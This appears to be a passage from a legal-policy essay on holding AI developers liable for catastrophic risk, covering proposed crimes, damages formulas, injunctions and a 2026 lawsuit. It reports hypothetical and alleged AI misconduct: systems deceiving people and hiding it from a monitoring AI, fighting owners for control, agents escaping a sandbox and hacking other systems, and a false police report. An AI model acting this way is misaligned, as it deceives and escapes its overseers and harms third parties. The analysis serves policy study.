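Her claim about endangerment is too strong. Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Independent Expert Panel for the Legal Definition of Ecocide* (2021) proposes a crime of severe environmental damage for the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. It points out that some crimes in the treaty already require no harmful result. A commander commits a war crime by launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive damage to the environment, even if the damage never happens. A person can commit genocide without succeeding in destroying a group. But these crimes require intention or knowledge,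 so convicting somebody who recklessly created a danger that caused no harm would still be new.

Punishing people for the risk they took would also be a large change from the court's default rule, which requires that a person mean to cause a result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Most judges and commentators take such knowledge to mean near certainty, and a developer who sees a 1% chance of extinction is nowhere near certain of it. For ecocide, the panel proposed a lower standard, awareness of a "substantial likelihood" of severe damage. Even this might not cover a 1% risk, so postericide would need a standard that depends on how much is at stake.

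The panel's draft also requires the act to be unlawful or "wanton", which means that the person recklessly disregarded damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected benefits. If postericide included such a test, a developer could argue that a chance of curing most diseases justified the risk.

The ecocide campaign also shows how long it can take to create a new international crime. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed the amendment in September 2024. It needs the support of two-thirds of the court's member states, followed by ratification, and The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* judged it too soon to expect that majority. Opinio Juris' *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of “Ecocide” (That Isn’t)* (2021) adds that the crime would apply only to states that accepted it, and that the states most likely to commit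 it would decline. Postericide would face the same problem, since the United States and China, home to the leading AI companies, do not belong to the court. National legislatures could act sooner, as France's has with ecocide, and a US law against postericide would apply directly to American executives.

### Omnicide and the need for intent

Another proposed crime is omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. Supporters of the proposal distinguish omnicide from genocide, the attempt to destroy a particular national, ethnic, racial or religious group. They want a separate treaty because new technologies could let many governments, and even small private groups, cause human extinction on their own.

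If omnicide is complete only when everyone is dead, no court will be left to punish it, so the law would have to rely on charges of attempt and conspiracy. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which preached that the end of the world was near, sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 without causing any known infections. Two years later it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas. If prosecutors could show that such a group wanted to kill everyone, they could charge it with attempted omnicide after a failed attack like the one in 1993.

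But ordinary laws against murder, conspiracy and biological weapons already cover almost everything such a group would do. The requirement of intent also excludes developers who hope their project will benefit everyone. A law could extend the crime of omnicide to people who knowingly run a high risk of destroying humanity, much as manslaughter extends the law of killing beyond murder, but omnicide would then differ little from postericide.

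### Driving the danger underground

McKinnon presents her case as unfinished. She leaves open which excuses should count, how a court would tell one danger from another, and how severe the punishment should be. She also worries that the new crime, postericide, could make international criminal law, which is already weak, more fragile. The University of Exeter lists postericide among her current projects.

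Her most serious doubt is whether the law would make people safer. The likely offenders are mostly rich and powerful, and they might try hard to hide what they were doing. She accepts that if this secrecy increased the danger, there would be a case for leaving the law as it is.

Suppose ten laboratories each run a project with a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, for a total risk of about 1%. A new law deters some of them, but the others continue in secret, where no outside expert checks their work, and the risk of each remaining project triples. If half of the laboratories stop, the total risk rises to about 1.5%. It falls below 1% only if more than two-thirds stop. In general, if secrecy multiplies the risk of a project by *k*, the law reduces the total risk only if it deters more than a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of the projects.

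Training the largest AI models is hard to hide because it requires huge data centres and many staff. But a company can work openly and still conceal the danger, for example by not testing for the abilities that would make its work illegal. Legislators could reduce this problem by promising immunity to people who report a danger and stop, and by making it a separate offence to skip the tests.

### Hanson's formula for near misses

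Civil damages avoid some of these difficulties, because a court can order a company to pay without proof that anyone there was reckless, but they do require an accident. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson says he expects accidents to come in time. He considers "foom", a scenario in which an AI system finds a secret way to improve itself, rapidly becomes far more capable, changes its values, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Because so many particular things must go wrong, he thinks there should be many similar incidents that stop short of catastrophe, such as a system trying and failing to hide its plans. If owners have to pay more the closer an incident comes to foom, their efforts to avoid these near misses should also make the catastrophe less likely.

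Hanson proposes damages of

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

where *H* is the harm to the victims. Legislators choose *M*, a fixed sum greater than zero, and *F*, a multiplier greater than one. *N* is how many of the following conditions contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It intentionally deceived people.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
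- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owner.

Suppose that *M* is $1 million, *F* is 3, and an incident causes $10 million of harm.

| Conditions that contributed | Damages |
|---|---|
| 0 | $11 million |
| 2 | $99 million |
| 4 | $891 million |
| 6 | about $8 billion |
| 8 | about $72 billion |

The fixed sum matters when an incident does little harm. If a system met all eight conditions but somebody stopped it after $1,000 of damage, its owner would still owe about $6.6 billion. Hanson would apply strict liability, under which the owner pays no matter how careful it was. Courts already apply strict liability to dynamite and pet tigers, because they find it hard to say how much care is enough. Hanson later added that much of the money should go to a wider group than the victims. If the victims received all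 of it, they could get $72 billion for $10 million of harm.

Even Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, commented that he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

Weil, who favours similar damages, says Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. In the interview with AXRP, Weil calls the formula fairly arbitrary and doubts that it would limit discretion as much as Hanson hopes. It gives every condition the same weight, although some are surely more alarming than others. Many are also matters of degree, so a jury might have to decide whether a system that was only partly self-improving counted as self-improving. That decision could triple the damages, from $24 billion to $72 billion if seven other conditions had already contributed.

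The conditions also describe only one kind of catastrophe. Suppose an AI model helps a terrorist make a pathogen that causes $10 million of harm but could have started a pandemic. If only the model's wide range of abilities contributed, the developer would owe $33 million. But an ordinary AI assistant that works as an agent on many kinds of task might meet two conditions whenever it makes a mistake. Its developer would then owe more than nine times the harm, even for a mistake that never threatened anyone's life.

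### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making AI developers pay for the risk they took. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. If a system caused a small harm in a way that suggested it could have caused a catastrophe, its developer would also pay the expected cost of that catastrophe.

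Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, and they sue. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

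| Part of the award | Calculation | Total | Per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 100 × $100,000 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Punitive damages | 0.2% × $1 trillion | $2 billion | $20 million |

The punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, because the danger was much larger than the harm. A developer that expects to pay that much has a reason to make the system safer, or to wait until it knows how.

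The sums become much larger when extinction is a possible outcome. In the AXRP interview, Weil gives another example, a system that might kill a million people, with a probability of one in 10,000, or might wipe out humanity, with a probability of one in a million. At $10 million a life, the expected cost is $1 billion for the smaller catastrophe and $80 billion for extinction, even though extinction is 100 times less likely.

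A company charged for the extinction risk it takes, rather than for the outcome, can pay only if the risk is very small. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, which would cover the expected cost of an extinction risk of about one in 600,000. Above that level, the company would face bankruptcy whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in ten. The threat of bankruptcy may deter it from taking any of these risks, but gives it no reason to choose a smaller one over a larger one.

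American law is also an obstacle. Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. A court hearing a case about a car crash considers whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth making. Similarly, it would probably not consider whether a company should have built an AI system at all. If nobody knows how to make such systems safe, victims may be unable to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Weil therefore wants courts to treat some AI development as abnormally dangerous, so that strict liability applies, but expects courts to hesitate.

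Punitive damages are even harder to obtain, because courts generally require malice or recklessness, much the same state of mind that a prosecutor would have to prove for postericide. Judges are also wary of punitive awards far larger than the compensation. In 2003, the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times the compensation, the participants in the clinical trial would receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the expected cost of the catastrophe.

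Weil argues that state courts could stop requiring recklessness, since a penalty can be too low to deter people whatever their state of mind. Polinsky and Shavell made a similar case decades ago and the courts did not follow them, so legislation is more likely to succeed.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill's supporters argued that it would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Days later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Liability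 for a hack normally covers the damage the hack did. To make companies pay for the risk of extinction as well, Congress would have to authorise something like Weil's punitive damages.

### What a jury can learn from a failure

Weil's method requires a jury to put a number on the risk, which experts cannot do reliably. If the 0.2% in the clinical trial case were wrong by a factor of ten, the right award could be $200 million or $20 billion.

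Weil replies that regulators need such an estimate too, if only implicitly, when they decide how strict a rule should be. They make it before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury knows which system failed and how. Regulators also need to know which precautions would work, while a jury only has to estimate the risk. Weil does not expect juries to be precise. Companies respond to the award they expect, so random errors matter little as long as juries are not consistently too harsh or too lenient. Juries may be consistently too harsh, however, because people who know that something went wrong tend to exaggerate how foreseeable it was.

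Suppose that before the trial, experts thought there was a 10% chance that the system would deceive people, and a 2% chance that a deceptive system would cause the catastrophe. The overall risk was then 0.2%. Once the system has deceived the participants, the jury knows it is deceptive, and the risk appears to have been 2%. Weil warns juries against relying too much on this knowledge, because the damages should reflect the risk the developer ought to have seen when it released the system. On that view, the award is based on the 0.2% risk and comes to $2 billion.

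However, a developer that pays $2 billion only in the one case in ten where the system turns out to be deceptive expects to pay $200 million, a tenth of the expected cost of the catastrophe. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match that cost. In general, if the catastrophe has probability *q* and would cost *L*, and a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit has probability *m*, the punitive damages have to be (*q* × *L*)/*m*. Weil's proposal allows this adjustment because it spreads the cost of the uninsurable risk over the cases that courts can handle.

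This is Becker's method of making up for an uncertain punishment with a harsher one, and it has the same limit. The sums for a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe are as follows.

| Chance of a near miss and a successful lawsuit | Punitive damages needed |
|---|---|
| Certain | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $20 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $200 billion |
| Zero | No amount is enough |

Weil told AXRP that liability insurance coverage currently tends to be limited to about $10 billion. A policy of that size would cover the award only if the chance of both a near miss and a successful lawsuit was at least one in five.

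### Rare and suppressed near misses

Weil concedes that the method works badly if near misses are unlikely. A company confident of avoiding them can ignore the punitive damages, and so can its insurer. Near misses could be unlikely with a very capable system that either behaved well or succeeded in doing something terrible. If the system waited until nobody could stop it, there would be no lawsuit beforehand.

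Weil thinks other failures are likely enough to matter. One system might aim only to finish its clinical trial, not to keep people from later discovering what it had done. Another might steal money to prepare for a takeover but fail because its operators shut it down. The damages could work without any lawsuit if companies expected to lose one and took enough care to avoid it. But the companies would have to expect a near miss, and Weil acknowledges not knowing how often dangerous systems would produce one.

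Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. Suppose the developer in the clinical trial case faces a 10% chance of paying $2 billion, an expected cost of $200 million. For $5 million, it could train the system not to lie to people in medical trials, which would cut the chance of a lawsuit to 1% but leave the system just as willing to deceive people elsewhere. For $100 million, it could remove the tendency to deceive, with the same effect on lawsuits. Either fix saves $180 million in expected damages, so the company would save more by choosing the $5 million one. Regulators would then lose a warning sign, and the risk of catastrophe would be almost as high as before.

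Weil recognises this problem and proposes that courts award the damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. A company would then save less by preventing incidents that have little to do with the larger danger. This might help, but the jury would have two hard tasks. It would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen and decide which precautions would have made that disaster less likely.

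Suppressing evidence may be cheaper for a company than preventing incidents. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company that fears a negligence suit may avoid investigating or recording the risks of its models, because victims could later use the records against it. Legislators could require these investigations, or let a company cite them as evidence that it took care. They could also impose strict liability for some risks, so that a company would have to pay regardless of what it knew and would gain less from not knowing.

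### How much to leave to the courts

van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a useful but subsidiary role. Courts can judge new technology case by case when written rules have fallen behind, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to follow safety rules, and sometimes to do more than the rules require. Until the United States has strong federal regulation of AI, tort law can fill part of the gap. If they had to choose between the two, however, they would probably choose regulation.

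To win a lawsuit, victims must trace their injury to a developer, but somebody whose bank password was stolen may never learn that an AI system helped the criminal. A final judgment can take years or even decades, and most claims end in settlements that create no new law. As with a fine, nobody can collect more than the company can pay.

Liability can also leave the most dangerous decisions to the people who underestimate the risk the most. Suppose five companies could each earn $1 billion by releasing similar systems, and the true expected damages from each release are $2 billion. All five should hold back, but if their own estimates range from $500 million to $4 billion, the most optimistic company will go ahead. Van der Merwe and colleagues want regulation partly because it can require precautions from every company, regardless of its own estimate.

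Weil, replying to their article, would make liability the centrepiece of AI governance and use other rules to fill the gaps. Legislators could settle the rules on damages in advance rather than wait for decades of lawsuits, and compulsory insurance would involve an insurer more cautious than an optimistic developer. Weil doubts that regulators could do better, because they know less about AI than the companies do and would make some rules too strict and others too lax. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so no agency can prescribe a method. Strict liability gives companies a reason to keep looking for precautions that no rule yet requires.

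This argument is strongest for harms that courts can compensate, but it contains an exception that matters for extinction. Weil writes that no set of rules could ensure safety "short of enforcing a global ban" on models beyond a certain capability threshold. Regulators can refuse permission to build a model without knowing how to make it safe, and a refusal works even if there would never have been a near miss. The evidence favours giving tort law the smaller role in preventing extinction. The disagreement is limited, since both sides want legislators to change liability law and neither would rely on lawsuits alone.

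Weil acknowledges that liability would leave substantial gaps. If Meta published a model, rivals learned from it, and OpenAI then rushed out a system that hurt people, no court would plausibly hold Meta liable for speeding up the race. Companies could also move to countries with weaker liability laws. A treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's judgments would help, but Weil doubts that it is feasible. If governments took over the leading AI projects, private lawsuits and most forms of regulation would become much less effective.

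## Asking a court to stop the dangerous act

A claim for damages has to wait until someone has been hurt, but a person who fears a disaster can ask a judge for an injunction, a court order that forbids an act in advance. Anyone who disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine or imprison them before the disaster happens. A court can grant an injunction even if no legislature foresaw the danger, as long as a claimant has a legal ground.

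### What a claimant must show

To get a permanent injunction, a claimant usually has to win at trial and show that money could not make up for the harm. Trials can take years, so people who fear an imminent disaster ask for a preliminary injunction, which halts the activity until the trial ends. According to Johnson, who examined the collider suits, an American court can hear such a request as little as ten days after the defendant learns of it.

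The judge considers how likely the claimant is to win and how badly the claimant needs the order now, and a strong showing on one makes up for a weaker showing on the other. In one common version of the test, the claimant only has to raise "serious questions" about the case if waiting would hurt the claimant far more than the order would hurt the defendant.

Extinction seems to meet these requirements easily, since no payment could make up for it, but courts rarely forbid an act just because it might injure somebody. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant has already been injured, and the court decides whether the defendant was careless. If the claimant sues beforehand, the court can find that the defendant is careless and still not know whether anybody would ever have been hurt, since even a bad driver may drive all day without hitting anyone.

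Judges are more comfortable with uncertainty about the law than with predicting future facts, which is harder. If neighbours sue to stop an airport from opening at night, everyone knows there will be noise, and the court only has to decide whether the neighbours have a right to quiet.

Courts also get little practice at stopping dangerous acts before they cause harm. Pedestrians cannot sue the driver who will hit them next year, because they don't know who it will be. If a drunken neighbour fires a gun in the front garden, the police can deal with it under existing laws. Where a statute already imposes a safety duty, a judge only has to find that the defendant is about to break it. The difficult cases are those where no specific rule forbids the act and the only objection is that it is too dangerous.

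American courts have sometimes acted in such cases. During the Second World War, a railway in the mountains of Kentucky asked a federal court to stop a mining company from removing the pillars of coal that held up the ground above its mine. Expert witnesses were evenly split on whether this would cause landslides. The trial judge refused the injunction, partly because a landslide would kill people only if a train was passing at the time. In 1946, the appeals court agreed that the odds were against such a disaster but reversed the decision, declaring that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Equity is the body of law that injunctions come from.

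Taken literally, that sentence would have required closing the railway too, since trains also kill people. The case supports stopping a danger whose mechanism everyone understands, such as a landslide, more strongly than it supports stopping any disaster somebody can imagine.

### The collider suits

The lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider were the main test of whether a court would stop an act because it might destroy the world. Critics feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would sink into the Earth and slowly consume it. They also feared that it might create strange matter, as critics of the New York collider had feared, or tip the surrounding space into a more stable state. That change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Opponents sued in four places.

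| Court | What the claimants wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich, Switzerland | An order against CERN | The court dismissed the case because a treaty gives CERN immunity |
| Germany | An order making the government use its membership of CERN to prevent operation at full power | The Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint in 2010 |
| European Court of Human Rights, Strasbourg | Interim measures to halt the start | The court refused in a short email that gave no reasons |
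| Hawaii, United States | A halt until the US government had assessed the environmental effects | The court dismissed the case in 2008, and an appeal failed in 2010 |

None of these courts decided whether the collider was safe. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued without a lawyer under a statute that requires the US government to study the environmental effects of its major projects. They argued that the statute applied because the United States had helped pay for the collider. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that their suit reflected a disagreement among scientists, but she found the American role too small for the statute to apply and suggested that the dispute belonged in politics. The appeals court added that a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner standing, the right to bring a case. Even if Wagner and Sancho had won, the statute would only have required a pause while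 officials wrote a report.

The German Constitutional Court came closest to discussing the substance. It held that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough, and that claimants could not make up for a weak argument by alleging enormous harm. Otherwise, anyone could block a research project by inventing a sufficiently terrible danger.

Johnson thinks opponents could have sued CERN directly in Illinois. CERN's immunity does not extend to American courts, and a laboratory near Chicago was to process a large share of the collider's data. But the opponents would still have needed a legal ground for stopping a machine that broke no specific rule. A suit for damages would be legally simple, and Johnson remarks that it would face only a practical problem, but it would come after the planet's destruction.

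In August 2008, a few weeks before the collider was due to start, the CERN physicist John Ellis told his colleagues that the best answer to the critics was to get the machine working, because within weeks everyone would know that the safety report was right. Johnson replies that this would prove nothing, because in the feared scenarios a black hole could grow slowly inside the Earth for a long time without being noticed. Starting the collider might end the argument, but only because it would then be too late to stop it. An electrical fault wrecked part of the machine nine days after it started, and the first collisions took place more than a year later.

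A judge who accepted Ellis's answer could never grant an injunction against a new danger, because every developer could offer to settle the question by going ahead.

### Where the usual tests fail

No court reached the merits, so Johnson works out how a judge might have decided them and finds that three standard legal tools fail.

The easy part of the test for a preliminary injunction is comparing the hardships. Stopping the collider would idle thousands of people and delay important discoveries, but losing the planet would be far worse. The judge must then decide whether the claimants have raised serious questions, but cannot check the physics and might have ten days to prepare. Ellis himself suggested that the main safety paper might be too difficult even for well-educated physicists from other fields.

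A court can hear experts, but each side brings its own. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to screen scientific testimony by considering whether the theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether the field generally accepts it.

Testing cannot settle the dispute, because running the collider is both the test and the act in dispute. Peer review favours CERN less than it seems to, because although the critics' papers did not appear in the leading journals, they were online, and CERN's physicists examined and answered some of their arguments.

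General acceptance strongly favours CERN, but Johnson gives it little weight because the claimants' complaint is that particle physicists have misjudged the danger of their own experiment. If those physicists had accepted the critics' theories, they would not have built the machine and there would have been no lawsuit. Johnson adds that physicists who testified against CERN might fear for their careers. That worry is reasonable but easy to overstate, because a real flaw in the safety argument would have put physicists and their families in danger too, giving anyone who found one a strong reason to speak up.

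Cost-benefit analysis fails because the result depends on figures that nobody can justify. Judge Richard Posner tried it on the New York collider. He estimated the benefits at $2.1 billion over ten years and the costs at $1.7 billion, a net benefit of $400 million. He then assumed a one in a million chance of catastrophe over that period and put the loss from extinction at $500 trillion after discounting. That makes the expected loss $500 million, so the project is worth minus $100 million.

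Posner admitted that his estimate of the benefits was arbitrary. He valued extinction at only $50,000 per life, because people will pay little to avoid tiny risks, and then doubled the total to allow for future people. Johnson objects that a person is equally dead whether the risk was large or small. If Posner's other figures stay the same, the other valuations Johnson discusses give very different results.

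| Loss from extinction | Basis | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | American common law awards no damages for death itself | $400 million |
| $180 trillion | $35,000 a life, with Posner's adjustments | $220 million |
| $500 trillion | $50,000 a life, with Posner's adjustments | −$100 million |
| $30 quadrillion | $5 million a life, present people only | About −$30 billion |
| $3.9 septillion | $129,000 for every year of life until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable | About −$4 quintillion |

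The probability raises the same problem. CERN's physicists wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". A judge could take this to mean a probability of zero or of one in a trillion. If the loss is infinite, the expected loss is zero if the probability is zero, but infinite if it is one in a trillion.

### Judging the people who assessed the risk

A court could refuse to hear any such case, but then scientists alone would decide whether their own experiments were safe. If it granted every request, anybody could halt research that was too complicated for a judge to follow. Johnson proposes that the judge examine the reliability of the people who assessed the risk, rather than the physics itself.

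The judge would consider whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly and whether the work is likely to contain mistakes, since how much a safety argument can be relied on depends on how likely it is to be sound. The judge would also look for self-interest, groupthink and other habits that lead honest people to overlook a danger. Courts already deal with such matters in fraud and medical malpractice cases, and engineers have learned to look for them too. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that damaged the shuttle's heat shield.

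Johnson's first impression was unfavourable to CERN, mainly because the argument against a black hole disaster kept changing. In 1999, physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could create a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might create one if space has extra dimensions. In 2003, a safety review relied on the prediction that any black hole would evaporate, but in 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory behind that prediction, questioned it. By 2008, the argument was that some black holes would grow too slowly to matter, and that the survival of eight white dwarf stars ruled out the more dangerous ones. Observations of five of those stars came from a single paper.

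Johnson concluded only that a judge should have heard the evidence, not that a court should have stopped the collider. The history can also be read more favorably to the physicists, who kept looking for weaknesses in their own case and replaced each argument with one that relied less on untested theory. The last argument depends on observable stars.

The method has a more basic limit. Deciding that CERN's assurances are worthless gives a judge no reason to think that the collider is dangerous. To grant an injunction, the judge still needs a rule about whom to favour when nobody trustworthy knows the answer. The Kentucky decision favours whoever's life is at risk. But almost every experiment at the edge of science relies on new theory and a small group of experts with careers at stake, so a court that combined the method with the Kentucky rule would stop much harmless research.

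Arvidsson's 2023 version of the reliability test does not use probabilities. This avoids one of the difficulties in Johnson's approach, where a judge who finds an assessor unreliable still has to work out how much more likely this makes the disaster. But any test without probabilities needs another way to dismiss fanciful claims, such as requiring the claimant to describe a plausible mechanism.

### The suit against the AI companies

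On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked the Superior Court in San Francisco to stop the development of more capable AI. The consumer group Public Citizen and three smaller organisations, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two orders the nonprofits want. One would forbid each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its best system on the day of filing. The other would forbid the companies to let AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. The companies could keep selling their existing models.

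No American statute forbids building an AI system because it is too capable, so the plaintiffs needed a broader law. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and lets a court forbid a practice that a company only proposes. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms the health of a community or interferes with its use of property. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), this property includes computer systems.

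Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing systems that break into other people's computers
- releasing systems that their developers may be unable to control

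The plaintiffs have the most evidence about hacking. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes how hundreds of AI agents got out of a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI in July, reached the internet and broke into another company's platform. The plaintiffs say OpenAI discovered this only days later. They also allege that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

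As evidence of the larger danger, the plaintiffs rely heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. The plaintiffs also cite a Google DeepMind paper that lists the permanent destruction of humanity as a possible harm of artificial general intelligence. Two days before the plaintiffs sued, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

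Courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, and these statements are hard to dismiss as the fears of outsiders. But some are weaker evidence than others. Altman made his remark months before OpenAI existed, and a future can go very badly without everybody dying. None of the statements describes how a particular model would cause extinction. A company that says a technology could be disastrous may also believe that its own safeguards are good enough.

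Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. By 13 November no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled, and no ruling had come to light by early December. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive the complaint, so their silence is little indication of how they will defend themselves.

### How the California case differs

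The nonprofits have avoided some of the problems that ended the collider cases. Their defendants do business in California, and no treaty protects them. The nonprofits also have a better claim to standing than Wagner had. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund says it moved resources from other work to deal with the risks of AI. In 2023, California's Supreme Court held that a similar loss was enough for a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing that defeated Wagner's appeal.

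The evidence of danger is also stronger for AI than it was for CERN's collider. CERN's physicists denied any danger, and their critics, who feared a black hole, could not point to even one smaller accident of that kind. The AI companies concede that the danger is real, and some of their systems have already escaped control. In 1892, a New York court refused to stop a builder from blasting rock beside a neighbour's property but invited the neighbour to come back if enough evidence accumulated. Unlike CERN's critics, critics of AI can collect evidence in this way.

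The companies would probably fail Johnson's reliability test. The science of controlling advanced AI is young and changes quickly, and the people who assess the risk work for businesses that profit from taking it. If OpenAI really took days to notice that its agents had broken out, a judge would have good reason to doubt its assurances about more capable agents.

Even so, the plaintiffs may struggle to get the order they want. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers their evidence of control problems substantial but their case for this injunction much more difficult. Hetzscholdt argues that the plaintiffs tend to equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it, although people safely use aircraft, medicines, and many other things they cannot fully predict.

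Judges normally tailor an order to the harm the plaintiffs have proved. If that harm is hacking, a judge could order the companies to test their agents only on machines without internet access. To justify a freeze on all more capable systems, the plaintiffs have to rely on what those systems might do. That is again an uncertain future injury, and the judge is no better placed to assess it than Gillmor was to assess black holes.

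The freeze would also be harder to define than an order to leave a collider switched off. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at writing, or equally able and much cheaper to run. The companies disagree about how to measure capability. A judge can punish people for contempt only if the order was clear about what they could not do, so the court would have to choose a measure, and companies could then try to evade it.

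Judge Gillmor's suggestion that the dispute belonged in politics could also come up again. California courts may decline an unfair competition claim that would require them to make complex economic policy. The defendants can point out that governments are already acting. On 29 September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord under which companies are asked to commission outside safety checks. The accord has no mandatory timetable and no sanctions, according to EconoTimes. The plaintiffs can answer that the lack of sanctions is a reason for a court to step in.

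A trial could also take years, while companies release new models every few months, so probably only a preliminary injunction would come soon enough. California normally requires a claimant who wins one to provide security for the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. Unless the judge set the amount low, four nonprofits could not come close to affording security for companies that earn billions of dollars a month.

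The companies also face legal pressure not to slow down together. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a September suit that accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down. A court order would give them some protection against such claims, since stopping because a judge ordered it is not conspiring with competitors.

Another request for an injunction may have had an effect without a ruling. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, but Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing, and that a spokesperson said it would not resume until more safeguards were in place.

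## What is lost when the law acts before the harm

Suppose OpenAI's pause in training prevented a catastrophe. Nobody could prove it, because the catastrophe never happened, and critics could say the company had stopped work for nothing. Any method of acting before the harm has this drawback, whether it relies on warning signs, risk ceilings, licences, fines for dangerous acts or injunctions. Acting early has other drawbacks, some of which are easier to reduce than others.

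### Success that nobody can prove

If an inspector closes a bridge and it stays up, there is no wreckage to show that it was unsafe, and drivers who have to take a longer route may reasonably wonder whether the closure was necessary.

Suppose a law cuts the risk of extinction from 0.2% a year to 0.1%. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 20 years rises from about 96% to about 98%, which saves about 155 million lives on average. But because survival is almost as likely without the law, surviving those 20 years is very weak evidence that the law worked.

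People still disagree about the millennium bug for this reason. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent as much as $500 billion on the problem, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that they wasted most of the money. Italy's official committee on the bug did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, yet neither suffered serious failures. Quiggin also explains why so few officials argued for spending less. Anyone who proposed fixing faults as they appeared would get little credit for the savings and a lot of blame for any breakdown, while supporters of a full repair programme could always say afterwards that it had worked.

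In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) defends the repairs by citing faults that engineers found beforehand. In 1997, Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped anyone from getting in or out. Thomas and Quiggin each had a reputation to defend, since Thomas led the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche's international work on the bug and Quiggin had publicly doubted the danger in 1999. Their evidence is compatible, because the faults could have been real and still cheap to fix as they appeared.

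Quiggin's best evidence is the comparison with countries that did little. Regulators trying to prevent extinction will never have such a comparison, because a country that let its companies build a dangerous AI system would endanger everyone else too. But they can collect Thomas's kind of evidence by testing systems and publishing the faults they find.

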